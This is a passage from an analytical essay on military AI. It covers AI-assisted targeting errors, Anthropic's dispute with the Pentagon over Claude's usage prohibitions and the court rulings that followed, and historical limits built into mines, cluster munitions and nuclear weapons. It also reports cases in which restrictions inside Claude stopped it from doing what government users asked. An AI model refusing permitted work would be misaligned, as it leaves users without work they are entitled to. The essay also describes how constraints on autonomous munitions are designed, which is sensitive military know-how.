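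The timing supports this view. The wall had gone up by 2016, before Maven existed, so the database was already wrong when the first algorithm was introduced. A wrong entry can also pass every later check. Staff estimating civilian harm look at who lives or works near a target, and if the file lists the building itself as a naval facility, they do not count the pupils inside.

American forces had made much the same mistake without AI. In May 1999 a bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers using old maps had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have caught the error still showed the embassy at its former address. Sullivan cites military research attributing about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

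This explains how the school got onto the list better than it explains why nobody took it off. The United States chose the date of the attack, so it could have allowed more time for checks. American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. If planners skipped it because they had 1,000 targets to get through, the software contributed by making such a long list manageable.

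Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, takes a position between the two. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths have often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". A rule that worked when a staff examined twenty targets a day may fail at 340, even if everyone follows it.

The continuity view fits Ukraine better. A pilot who marks a truck and then loses the link is in roughly the position of a gunner who has fired a shell and cannot call it back, a situation the law has always dealt with. The view fits drones that search for their own targets much less well. In Gaza, the answer depends on whose account is right. If the military is right, analysts had to examine every target under ordinary directives, and any officer who spent only 20 seconds on one was breaking the rules. If Abraham's sources are right,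 the army did set a specific rule for Lavender, which allowed officers to trust the system.

Five kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings.

| Evidence | Favours continuity if | Favours missing rules if |
|---|---|---|
| The target's history in the software's logs | Planners had already scheduled the site before the software ranked it | The software proposed it or moved it up the list |
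| Time spent reviewing each target | It stayed about the same after AI arrived | It fell as the list grew |
| Share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected | It changed only when the quality of the list did | It fell towards zero although the error rate did not |
| Use of optional checks | Commanders often skipped them before AI too | They began skipping them when software supplied the targets |
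| Wrongful strikes under unchanged rules | Equally common with and without AI | More common with AI |

The Pentagon's investigators can probably fill in the first, second and fourth rows for Minab. Israel should have similar records of who approved which name and when. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a timestamp, the model version and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision. For Ukraine's cheaper drones, much of the evidence may not exist, because the drone destroys its guidance module on impact and the pilot's video stops when the link is lost.

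## Can the companies that supply AI models set the rules for military use?

The language model inside Maven, Claude, is made by the American company Anthropic, whose terms prohibited two military uses from the start. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both prohibitions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a security risk and began moving its classified work to other suppliers' models. A supplier can set rules before its model is fielded, but Anthropic's lasted only until the Pentagon objected and found other suppliers.

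### How a supplier can limit a model

A language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its supplier can limit it in several ways before any military unit receives it. A rifle maker, by comparison, can refuse to sell to an army but has no say over a rifle it has already sold.

| Method | How it limits the user | Claude on the Pentagon's systems |
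|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The customer promises to avoid certain uses | Two uses barred |
| Training | The model declines certain tasks | A separate version, tailored to government work |
| Live safeguards | Software beside the model flags or blocks requests | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing |
| Hosting | A supplier that runs the model itself can watch its use and cut it off | Anthropic could not see requests or shut the model down |

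American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The government version, Claude Gov, reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms in March 2025. Claude Gov's usage terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

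The court called these terms a "purely contractual limit". If a unit had let Claude choose a drone's targets without human approval, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

Terms of use are also harder to apply to a language model than to a bomb. The same model can summarise reports and rank targets, so the terms have to describe uses, and the supplier and the military may disagree about which description fits a task.

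### From contract to ban

Anthropic's two prohibitions were in force in July 2025, when it won a two-year contract, one of the Pentagon's four for AI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the work was for key national security missions. The Pentagon had not called the prohibitions a risk, and its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work under the same terms after 18 months of vetting.

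That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked for a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

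Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email all winter. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

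Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed up to six months to phase the products out, so Claude was still in the department's systems when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February.

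Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. They included that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and that the company had grown hostile in the press. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

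| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" sabotages a system | The risk that "any person" sabotages or manipulates a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Where the danger lies | Nowhere special, since Anthropic cannot reach a model it has delivered | In limits that Anthropic puts into the model beforehand |
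| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government's remaining case rested on distrust, including a fear that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before handing it over.

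The Washington judges refused in April to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of wartime purchasing. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

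In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote the majority opinion for himself and Rao, giving two main reasons for finding a risk. Restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform.

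Lin had reviewed similar evidence and found it weak. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. He identified nothing Anthropic did to stop it, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

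Lin's account better explains what happened. But the appeals court was applying a broader law, and it treated weighing a new technology's risks as the defence secretary's job. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the charge of retaliation, which was that the Pentagon had left Anthropic alone through years of public advocacy and acted only when the company rejected the clause.

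Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). If the majority's ruling stands and a supplier discloses a limit it has built into its model, the Pentagon can cite that limit as evidence that the model is a security risk.

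Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the two sides do not appear to have settled. Even a complete win for Anthropic would not restore the two prohibitions, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

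### What the other suppliers accepted

Only part of the other companies' terms is public. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with the four suppliers, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

xAI accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026, according to press reports, and announced no exceptions. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose. Its contract is said to state that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a model is intended for restricts a user very little.

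OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published some of the wording. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike. However, OpenAI said that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing. A few days later, after public criticism, the company added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

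OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards it controlled and its own security-cleared staff involved. Amodei told Anthropic's employees that these safeguards were "safety theater". By OpenAI's account, it accepted looser wording than Anthropic but kept more technical control. That control would matter only if OpenAI were willing to use it against its customer, and no public case shows it doing so.

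Suppliers have also loosened their terms without an ultimatum. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. After its employees protested against Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

### The June 2026 order

According to Constantin, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. The memorandum also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

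There is a good reason for such a rule, because commanders don't want a tool that changes or stops working during a campaign. But it also limits what a supplier can do if it discovers that the military is breaking the contract, and a supplier that finds a dangerous fault would have to wait for permission to fix it. Because of the ban on later changes, a supplier's main chance to set a limit is before delivery, but by then it has normally had to accept "any lawful use" to win the contract.

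### Who should decide

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but they did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. That would be unworkable with a missile on its way.

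The prohibitions fell short of a veto, since the Pentagon had accepted them in advance and worked under them for about two years. But somebody has to interpret a term such as "lethal autonomous warfare" during an operation, and a supplier that claims the final say on what it means has something close to a veto. An article in the national security law publication Lawfare accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some "concerning vendor reliability issues".

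The government's case is weaker where it relies on the word "lawful", because the most specific American rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own, and the Pentagon can change or waive them. The law of armed conflict would still apply, but beyond that "any lawful use" largely means any use the Pentagon currently permits.

Anthropic made one argument about reliability and another about the law. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the company knew its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier knows a great deal about how its model fails, but Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so an unreliable one should fail the Pentagon's review. The contract term is therefore useful mainly if the Pentagon waives that review or conducts it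 carelessly. The reliability argument also no longer applies once the models are good enough.

Anthropic's argument about the law does not weaken over time. The company wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, and a model can combine millions of records into profiles that no staff of analysts would have time to compile. Each step may be legal even if Congress never considered the result. This is a strong reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to let a company fill the gap by contract.

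The third view is that legislatures should decide. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by changing companies, and neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive could rewrite it alone. Congress did this for nuclear weapons with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Senate committee's draft for the 2027 defence bill is an attempt at something similar for AI, but it is not yet law. The European Union's main AI law does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Constantin points out that a European company refusing a military use would therefore have only its contract to rely on.

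Legislatures have the best claim to set the rules for military AI, but they have not done so. Until they do, the practical options are the Pentagon's rules alone or those rules plus whatever a supplier can negotiate.

### Did the terms change any use?

Anthropic's terms were a rule set in advance. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare from the first day the Pentagon used Claude, and there is no public evidence that the department had previously used a language model for that purpose.

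There is no public evidence that the terms stopped or altered a military operation. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same month that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the terms prohibited things the department did not want to do, much like the ban on blinding lasers. But the Pentagon may have wanted to keep both options open, which would explain why it fought so hard over the terms. Classified programme files might settle this. Anthropic's records would help little, because the company could not see how the department used Claude.

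The two prohibitions also leave out the most common military use, which is software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Maven supported strikes in Iran this way. A supplier worried about officers approving recommendations in seconds would have needed a different clause, perhaps one setting a minimum review time, and a way to check that officers followed it.

The Pentagon was on course to replace Anthropic's products in about seven months. On 5 March its chief information officer gave units 180 days to remove them. By June the department was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September its chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads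 off Anthropic by October*, also reports early deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

During those months Anthropic had some bargaining power, which may be why Michael was still negotiating after the designation. It also had some leverage wherever its model was hard to replace. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defending computer networks, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. But defending networks involves neither of the prohibited uses, so this doesn't show that the government would have accepted the prohibitions to get a better model.

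The Pentagon would have found it harder to avoid restrictions that its suppliers all insisted on. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers supplied the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is in the Pentagon's contract with its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI added an explicit clause on domestic surveillance within days of the ban on Anthropic, when the dispute had made the subject hard to avoid. The Pentagon accepted the clause even though it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on a similar prohibition. However, the clause covers only intentional surveillance, and part of Anthropic's concern was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

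## Did limits built into earlier weapons work?

Anthropic's two prohibitions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Engineers built limits into some earlier weapons themselves, such as sea mines that disarm when they break loose, landmines that blow themselves up and nuclear bombs that need a code. These limits are the closest precedents for an alignment constraint, because they work without anyone obeying an order at the time. But someone still has to install them. Armed forces did so fairly readily when the limits also served their own purposes, but otherwise they often left them out, took years to add them or dropped the requirement.

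### Sea mines that break loose

A moored contact mine floats below the surface on a cable and explodes when a ship hits it. Russia and Japan both laid these mines in their war of 1904–05, and the mines went on damaging merchant ships after the fighting ended. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the dominant naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on mines without anchors, while rising powers wanted to keep a cheap weapon that could block a port or slow a pursuer.

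The compromise was Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which required two limits in the design of contact mines. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke from their moorings, and unanchored mines had to do so within an hour of leaving their owner's control. An hour was long enough for a fleeing warship to drop mines behind it and escape, but short enough to spare most merchant ships that came by later.

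The convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War, when navies laid about 204,500 mines. Bagby (1925), an American naval officer who had worked with mines, wrote in *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* that navies had "quite generally disregarded" the two design rules except where following them suited the side laying the mines. Bagby added that the US Navy did build its anchored mines to disarm if they broke adrift. Its drifting mines had a valve that sank them after an hour.

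Mines often broke loose. By early 1916 the Dutch government had counted 918 on its beaches: 484 British, 175 German, 58 French and 201 of unknown origin. *Dominion*, a New Zealand newspaper, claimed in *Peril From Drifting Mines* (1917) that very few of the German ones were dead, but it was writing from an Allied country during the war. The neutral Dutch had carefully avoided saying which mines were still live, so their count cannot show which navy's disarming devices worked.

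By the Second World War, British mines had a switch that closed only when the mine was pulling upwards on its mooring with its full buoyancy. If the cable broke, a strong spring opened the switch, even with a heavy length of rope still hanging from the mine. Wadlow's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Naval Mining*, a paper read to British engineers in 1948, lists this switch among the features that kept a mine from exploding aboard the ship that laid it. The navy therefore gave up very little by protecting merchant shipping in this way.

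British mines could also carry a timer that disconnected the detonator, or flooded and sank the mine, after a set number of weeks. Clocks were hard to get in wartime, so engineers built a timer in which an electric current slowly dissolved a piece of copper. It could run up to 30% early but not late, so any error was on the safe side.

Navies had their own reasons to want mines that expire. Bagby reports that in the First World War the Germans mined the approaches to Wilhelmshaven so thoroughly that their own fleet could no longer operate from the port. After American aircraft mined North Vietnam's harbours in 1972, the peace agreement obliged the United States to clear them, which is safer if the mines have already expired.

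Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded that the two world wars had amply shown the 1907 controls to be inadequate. This conclusion is fair for the convention as a whole, which also tried, with little success, to protect merchant shipping from deliberately laid minefields. The disarming rule did somewhat better, because at least two large navies built it into their mines.

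The requirement that naval mines disarm themselves if they break loose may have failed in the Black Sea. Pedrozo (2024), a retired US Navy lawyer, reports in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* that navies have found more than 100 floating mines there since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He blames Russia and concludes that many of the mines stayed live after breaking loose. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, is more cautious, because Russia seized Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014, so a mine's make does not prove who laid it, and nobody has established whether the loose mines had disarming devices. At least one was probably live, since a drifting mine apparently damaged a Romanian minesweeper in September 2022.

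Neither Russia nor Ukraine has clearly joined the convention. Chatham House says the convention's rules bind every country anyway, as customary law. Plotnikov doubts that the treaty itself does, but thinks the principles behind it bind everyone. On either view, the practical problem is that an outsider can check a mine's disarming switch only by recovering the mine.

### Landmines that destroy themselves

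According to Watts, the law professor who studied which weapons lend themselves to rules, well-run armies lay landmines mainly to slow attackers or steer them into gunfire. They often need the mines for only hours or days, but people found live mines in the American South a century after the Civil War. Mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or artillery are especially hard to deal with because nobody knows exactly where each one landed.

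A 1980 protocol mentioned devices to neutralise such mines but did not say how reliable they had to be. The amended protocol of 1996 did. Under its technical annex, every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that deactivates it. For 1,000 activated mines, the standard works out as follows:

- **Within 30 days,** at least 900 must have destroyed themselves, which leaves at most 100.
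- **After 120 days,** no more than one of the original 1,000 may still function as a mine.

If the first mechanism fails in 100 of 1,000 mines, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of those 100. The back-up is usually a battery that runs flat, after which the mine cannot fire. Failure rates of 10% for the first mechanism and 1% for the back-up give the required one in 1,000 if the two fail independently. The 99 disabled mines still contain explosive, so a clearance team has to treat each one as if it were live.

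The United States pressed for this standard and could easily meet it. Its scatterable mines already destroyed themselves after four hours to 15 days, and an army that hopes to counter-attack does not want its own live mines in the way. The standard was more expensive for countries with simpler mines. The protocol let them put off compliance for up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia were among those that did.

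Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War suggests that self-destruct mechanisms fail much more often in war than their makers report. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, examined the results in 2002. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroyed themselves on time, which would have left about 12. A contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977.

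Even if the other sectors had no leftover mines, the failure rate would be about 1.7%, which is more than 160 times the Pentagon's figure but well within the 10% that the protocol allows. The count can't show whether the mines met the limit of one in 1,000, because nobody recorded how many of the leftover mines could still have gone off. Some may never have armed, and the protocol's limits apply only to activated mines.

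In 2020 a Pentagon official put the chance of an American mine staying active past its set time at six in a million. The Kuwait figures don't disprove this, since most of those mines may have been inert, but they are a good reason to distrust a rate based only on the owner's tests.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines made no exception for self-destructing mines. Its supporters wanted a rule that a soldier or inspector could apply on sight, and a scattered mine looks much the same whether or not its timer works. Watts finds that the 1996 protocol added little to what careful attention to civilians would already have required. This understates the value of the protocol's two figures, which, unlike a general duty of care, gave engineers a target they could test against.

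### The 1% limit on cluster munitions

If the small bombs, or bomblets, in a cluster munition fail to explode, they lie on the ground much like landmines. The United States did not join the 2008 ban on these weapons. Instead, Defence Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy in June of that year under which American forces would, after 2018, use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, the commander for the region had to approve any use of cluster munitions that exceeded this limit.

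The limit would have made a large difference. A rocket launcher's full load of twelve M26 rockets carried 7,728 bomblets. At a 1% failure rate, about 77 would not explode, compared with more than 1,200 at 16%, a rate recorded in American testing.

The limit never took effect. On 30 November 2017, about a year before the deadline, Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy with one that let forces keep their older cluster munitions until they had enough better ones, and set no date for that. At a time of high tension with North Korea, the Pentagon argued that the replacements had taken longer than expected and that giving up the old stock would leave a serious gap in a large war.

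The army had begun buying a partial substitute, a rocket warhead that scatters tungsten fragments instead of bomblets and so leaves almost nothing unexploded. But it had no equivalent for its large stock of artillery shells filled with bomblets. Ten years was only enough time to develop one replacement, and the policy imposed no penalty for falling behind.

Even weapons that passed the test might not have met the limit in battle. The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, failed about 1% of the time in tests. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, studied sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and found that about 10% had failed. For older bomblets, manufacturers have tended to claim failure rates of 2–5%, while clearance teams have often reported 10–30%. Clearance teams go where the problem is worst, so their figures may be too high, but bomblets do fail more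 often on soft soil or in trees than on a hard test range.

Congress used the same 1% figure in a law restricting exports of cluster munitions, and that limit outlasted the Pentagon's. But in July 2023 President Biden waived the restriction to send Ukraine cluster shells that, by the Pentagon's figure, left up to 2.35% of their bomblets unexploded.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe. American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons there. At one base they found American bombs loaded on fighter aircraft with German pilots, and the only visible sign of American custody was a young sentry with a rifle. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist travelling with the group, looked for a more secure way to control the weapons. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory,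 had been working on a coded lock that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered the right number.

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those already deployed in Europe. The locks were a physical means of enforcing the president's existing claim to sole control, but the order did not settle when a president should use the bomb.

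Many officers disliked the code locks. They worried that a lock might jam in battle or that the code might not arrive in time, and they took the locks to mean that their own people could not be trusted. The US Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles, arguing that a submarine might be out of contact when it needed the code. In Britain, the Royal Navy objected that it would be offensive to suggest its senior officers might defy orders, according to archive papers that the BBC reported in 2007.

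Fitting the locks was slow. In 1974 Greece and Turkey, which both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, clashed over Cyprus. That year Defence Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons, shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield, still had no coded lock. The army and air force apparently finished fitting theirs in about 1976, 14 years after Kennedy's order.

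The best-known story about the codes is disputed and concerns another weapon. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman long-range missiles in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the air force had kept their unlock code at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would never delay a launch. In 2014 the air force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. No public document settles the matter. The Minuteman lock was part of the launch system, not one of the devices Kennedy ordered for Europe, so the story does not show that those devices were useless. If Blair was right, though, the air force was allowed to choose the code for a lock that was supposed to restrain it.

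Nobody has publicly identified an unauthorised nuclear attack that a lock prevented. The nearest thing to a test came when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine while Moscow kept the codes to their locks. Ukraine could probably have bypassed the locks eventually, although experts disagree about how long that would have taken. Under heavy American and Russian pressure, it had given up the warheads by 1996 in return for money and security assurances. The locks made the weapons less useful to Ukraine during the negotiations, but they did not decide the outcome.

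### Why some limits lasted

| | Sea mines that disarm | Self-destructing landmines | Nuclear locks | 1% limit on bomblets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | Low | Low for the United States, higher for armies with simpler mines | Possible delay in using the weapon | High, because much of the stock would fail |
| Who could remove the limit | The navy ordering the mine | The army ordering the mine | The government that owned the weapon, but not the unit holding it | The Pentagon, by memo |
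| Could outsiders measure compliance? | Only by recovering mines | Partly, from clearance work | No | Partly, from clearance work |
| Was there a substitute for the unrestricted weapon? | Yes, the same mine with a switch | Yes, the same mine with a timer | Yes, the same bomb with a lock | Only for some rockets |
| Result | Uneven compliance, but in use for a century | Lasted in American mines | Lasted, after slow fitting | Dropped before it took effect |

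Limits mostly worked when they took little military capability away from the user. A mine that disarms when it breaks loose is just as dangerous to enemy ships while it is moored, and a locked bomb is as powerful as an unlocked one. The cluster munition limit, however, would have taken weapons away from commanders who expected to need them. Whether a substitute exists is largely part of the same explanation, because a user with a good substitute loses little by accepting a limit.

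Many officers thought the nuclear locks were too burdensome, so burden alone doesn't explain why the locks survived. They lasted because the people who wanted them had authority over the people they restrained. A president could impose a lock on an allied pilot or a junior officer, who had no way to remove it. The Pentagon's cluster munitions policy, by contrast, restrained the department that wrote it.

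Being able to measure compliance helped less than one might expect. The 1% limit was the most precise of the four and the only one that a government openly abandoned. The figure made the retreat easy for critics to see and gave Congress a threshold for its export law, but it also let the Pentagon calculate exactly how much of its stock it was about to lose. By contrast, outsiders could not routinely check the disarming devices in British and American sea mines.

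All four limits came after the weapons they governed. Diplomats wrote the mine rules after the Russo-Japanese War, and the other three limits came years or decades after fielding. Kennedy's order shows that a government can add a limit to weapons already in service, at least when it owns, guards and can count them, but nobody could add a timer to a mine already in the ground.

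## Which limits can be built into military AI before it is fielded?

Before fielding an AI weapon, engineers can fairly reliably limit where and when it attacks. Limits on what it attacks are only as reliable as its ability to identify what it detects. Nobody has found a good way to build in the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive. A force that buys an AI weapon can put limits in the first contract, provided it can say precisely what the weapon must not do.

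### From a rule to a constraint

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program moral rules into machines, distinguishes rules from constraints. Rules usually specify what a system may do in a given setting, while constraints specify what must never happen. If a system can satisfy a constraint, its designers can be mathematically certain that it will never reach the forbidden state. That certainty covers only the condition they wrote into the code, which may differ from what the commander intended.

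Suppose a brigade commander wants a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for 40 minutes. Turning that order into built-in limits takes six steps.

1. State the rule in words that need no judgement. "Only armoured vehicles, only in this valley, only from 06:00 to 06:40" will do, but "only where civilians are unlikely" won't.
2. Turn it into conditions the munition can measure. The valley becomes a set of map coordinates, the period becomes a clock reading, and "armoured vehicle" becomes a score from the software that classifies objects in the camera image. The conditions need margins. If jamming leaves the munition unsure of its position by 300 metres, it should stay at least 300 metres inside the boundary.
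3. Choose where to enforce each condition. A hardware timer can cut power to the fuse at 06:40 whatever the software does. The flight software can refuse to start a dive outside the valley. Training can teach the classifier to tell armoured vehicles from buses. The operator's screen can block a launch until someone has drawn an area.
4. Test the limits in bad conditions, including jamming, smoke, decoys and out-of-date maps.
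5. Fix who may change them. The crew might be free to shrink the area, while only brigade headquarters can enlarge it and only the defence ministry can add a type of target.
6. Log every change, with the old and new settings, the person responsible, the time and the version of the classifier.

The third step involves a trade-off, because hardware limits are the hardest to evade but also the hardest to adjust when the plan changes. Software limits are easier to adjust, so the fifth step matters more for them. The nuclear locks lasted partly because the people they restrained could not remove them, whereas a crew that can redraw its own area is not restrained in that way.

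*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the last few steps. Software would execute the rules of engagement as clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For certain kinds of attack, the weapon could fire only if several designated officers each released a separate electronic interlock, so one hacked component could not authorise force. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as an example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Its proposal is a good way to decide who may release a limit, but it doesn't help with the second step, because the software still needs something it can measure to apply a clause.

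Some weapons in service already work roughly like the munition in the valley. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick a particular ship out of a group, within limits that people set before launch. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that commanders of such systems should set the purpose, rules and constraints beforehand rather than manage each action. If armed forces follow that advice, much of human control will come from the built-in limits, and a badly drawn area will be a serious command failure.

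### Why an area limit does more than a confidence threshold

Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition's classifier flags 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. If the munition searches a district with 1,000 objects, 10 of which are targets, it would flag an average of 9.5 targets and 19.8 other objects. About two-thirds of the objects it flags would not be targets, because the district has 99 times as many other objects as targets.

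Now the commander limits the munition to a valley that holds 50 objects, including the same 10 targets. It still flags 9.5 targets, but with only 40 other objects to misidentify, it raises 0.8 false alarms. The munition destroys itself in its first attack, so the chance that it hits the wrong thing falls from about two in three to one in thirteen, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

In general:

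share of alarms that are correct = (0.95 × targets) ÷ (0.95 × targets + 0.02 × other objects)

The area limit reduces the number of other objects the munition scans. The alternative is to raise the confidence threshold, the score an object must reach before the munition treats it as a target. A higher threshold brings the rate of wrong flags below 2%, but it also brings the share of targets caught below 95%, because some real targets are partly hidden or badly lit and score poorly. To get down to 0.8 false alarms across the whole district, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall to about 0.08%. If the scores for targets and for other objects follow two bell curves of equal width, the classifier would then catch only about 71% of targets.

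| | Whole district | Valley only | Whole district, higher threshold | 50 objects picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects searched | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Targets among them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Targets flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 19.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 92% | 90% | 32% |

The last column shows that the benefit comes from human knowledge of where the targets are. Limiting the weapon to the valley raises the share of correct alarms because somebody already knew that the targets were there. An area drawn at random would not change that share. If the knowledge is wrong, the limit does little good.

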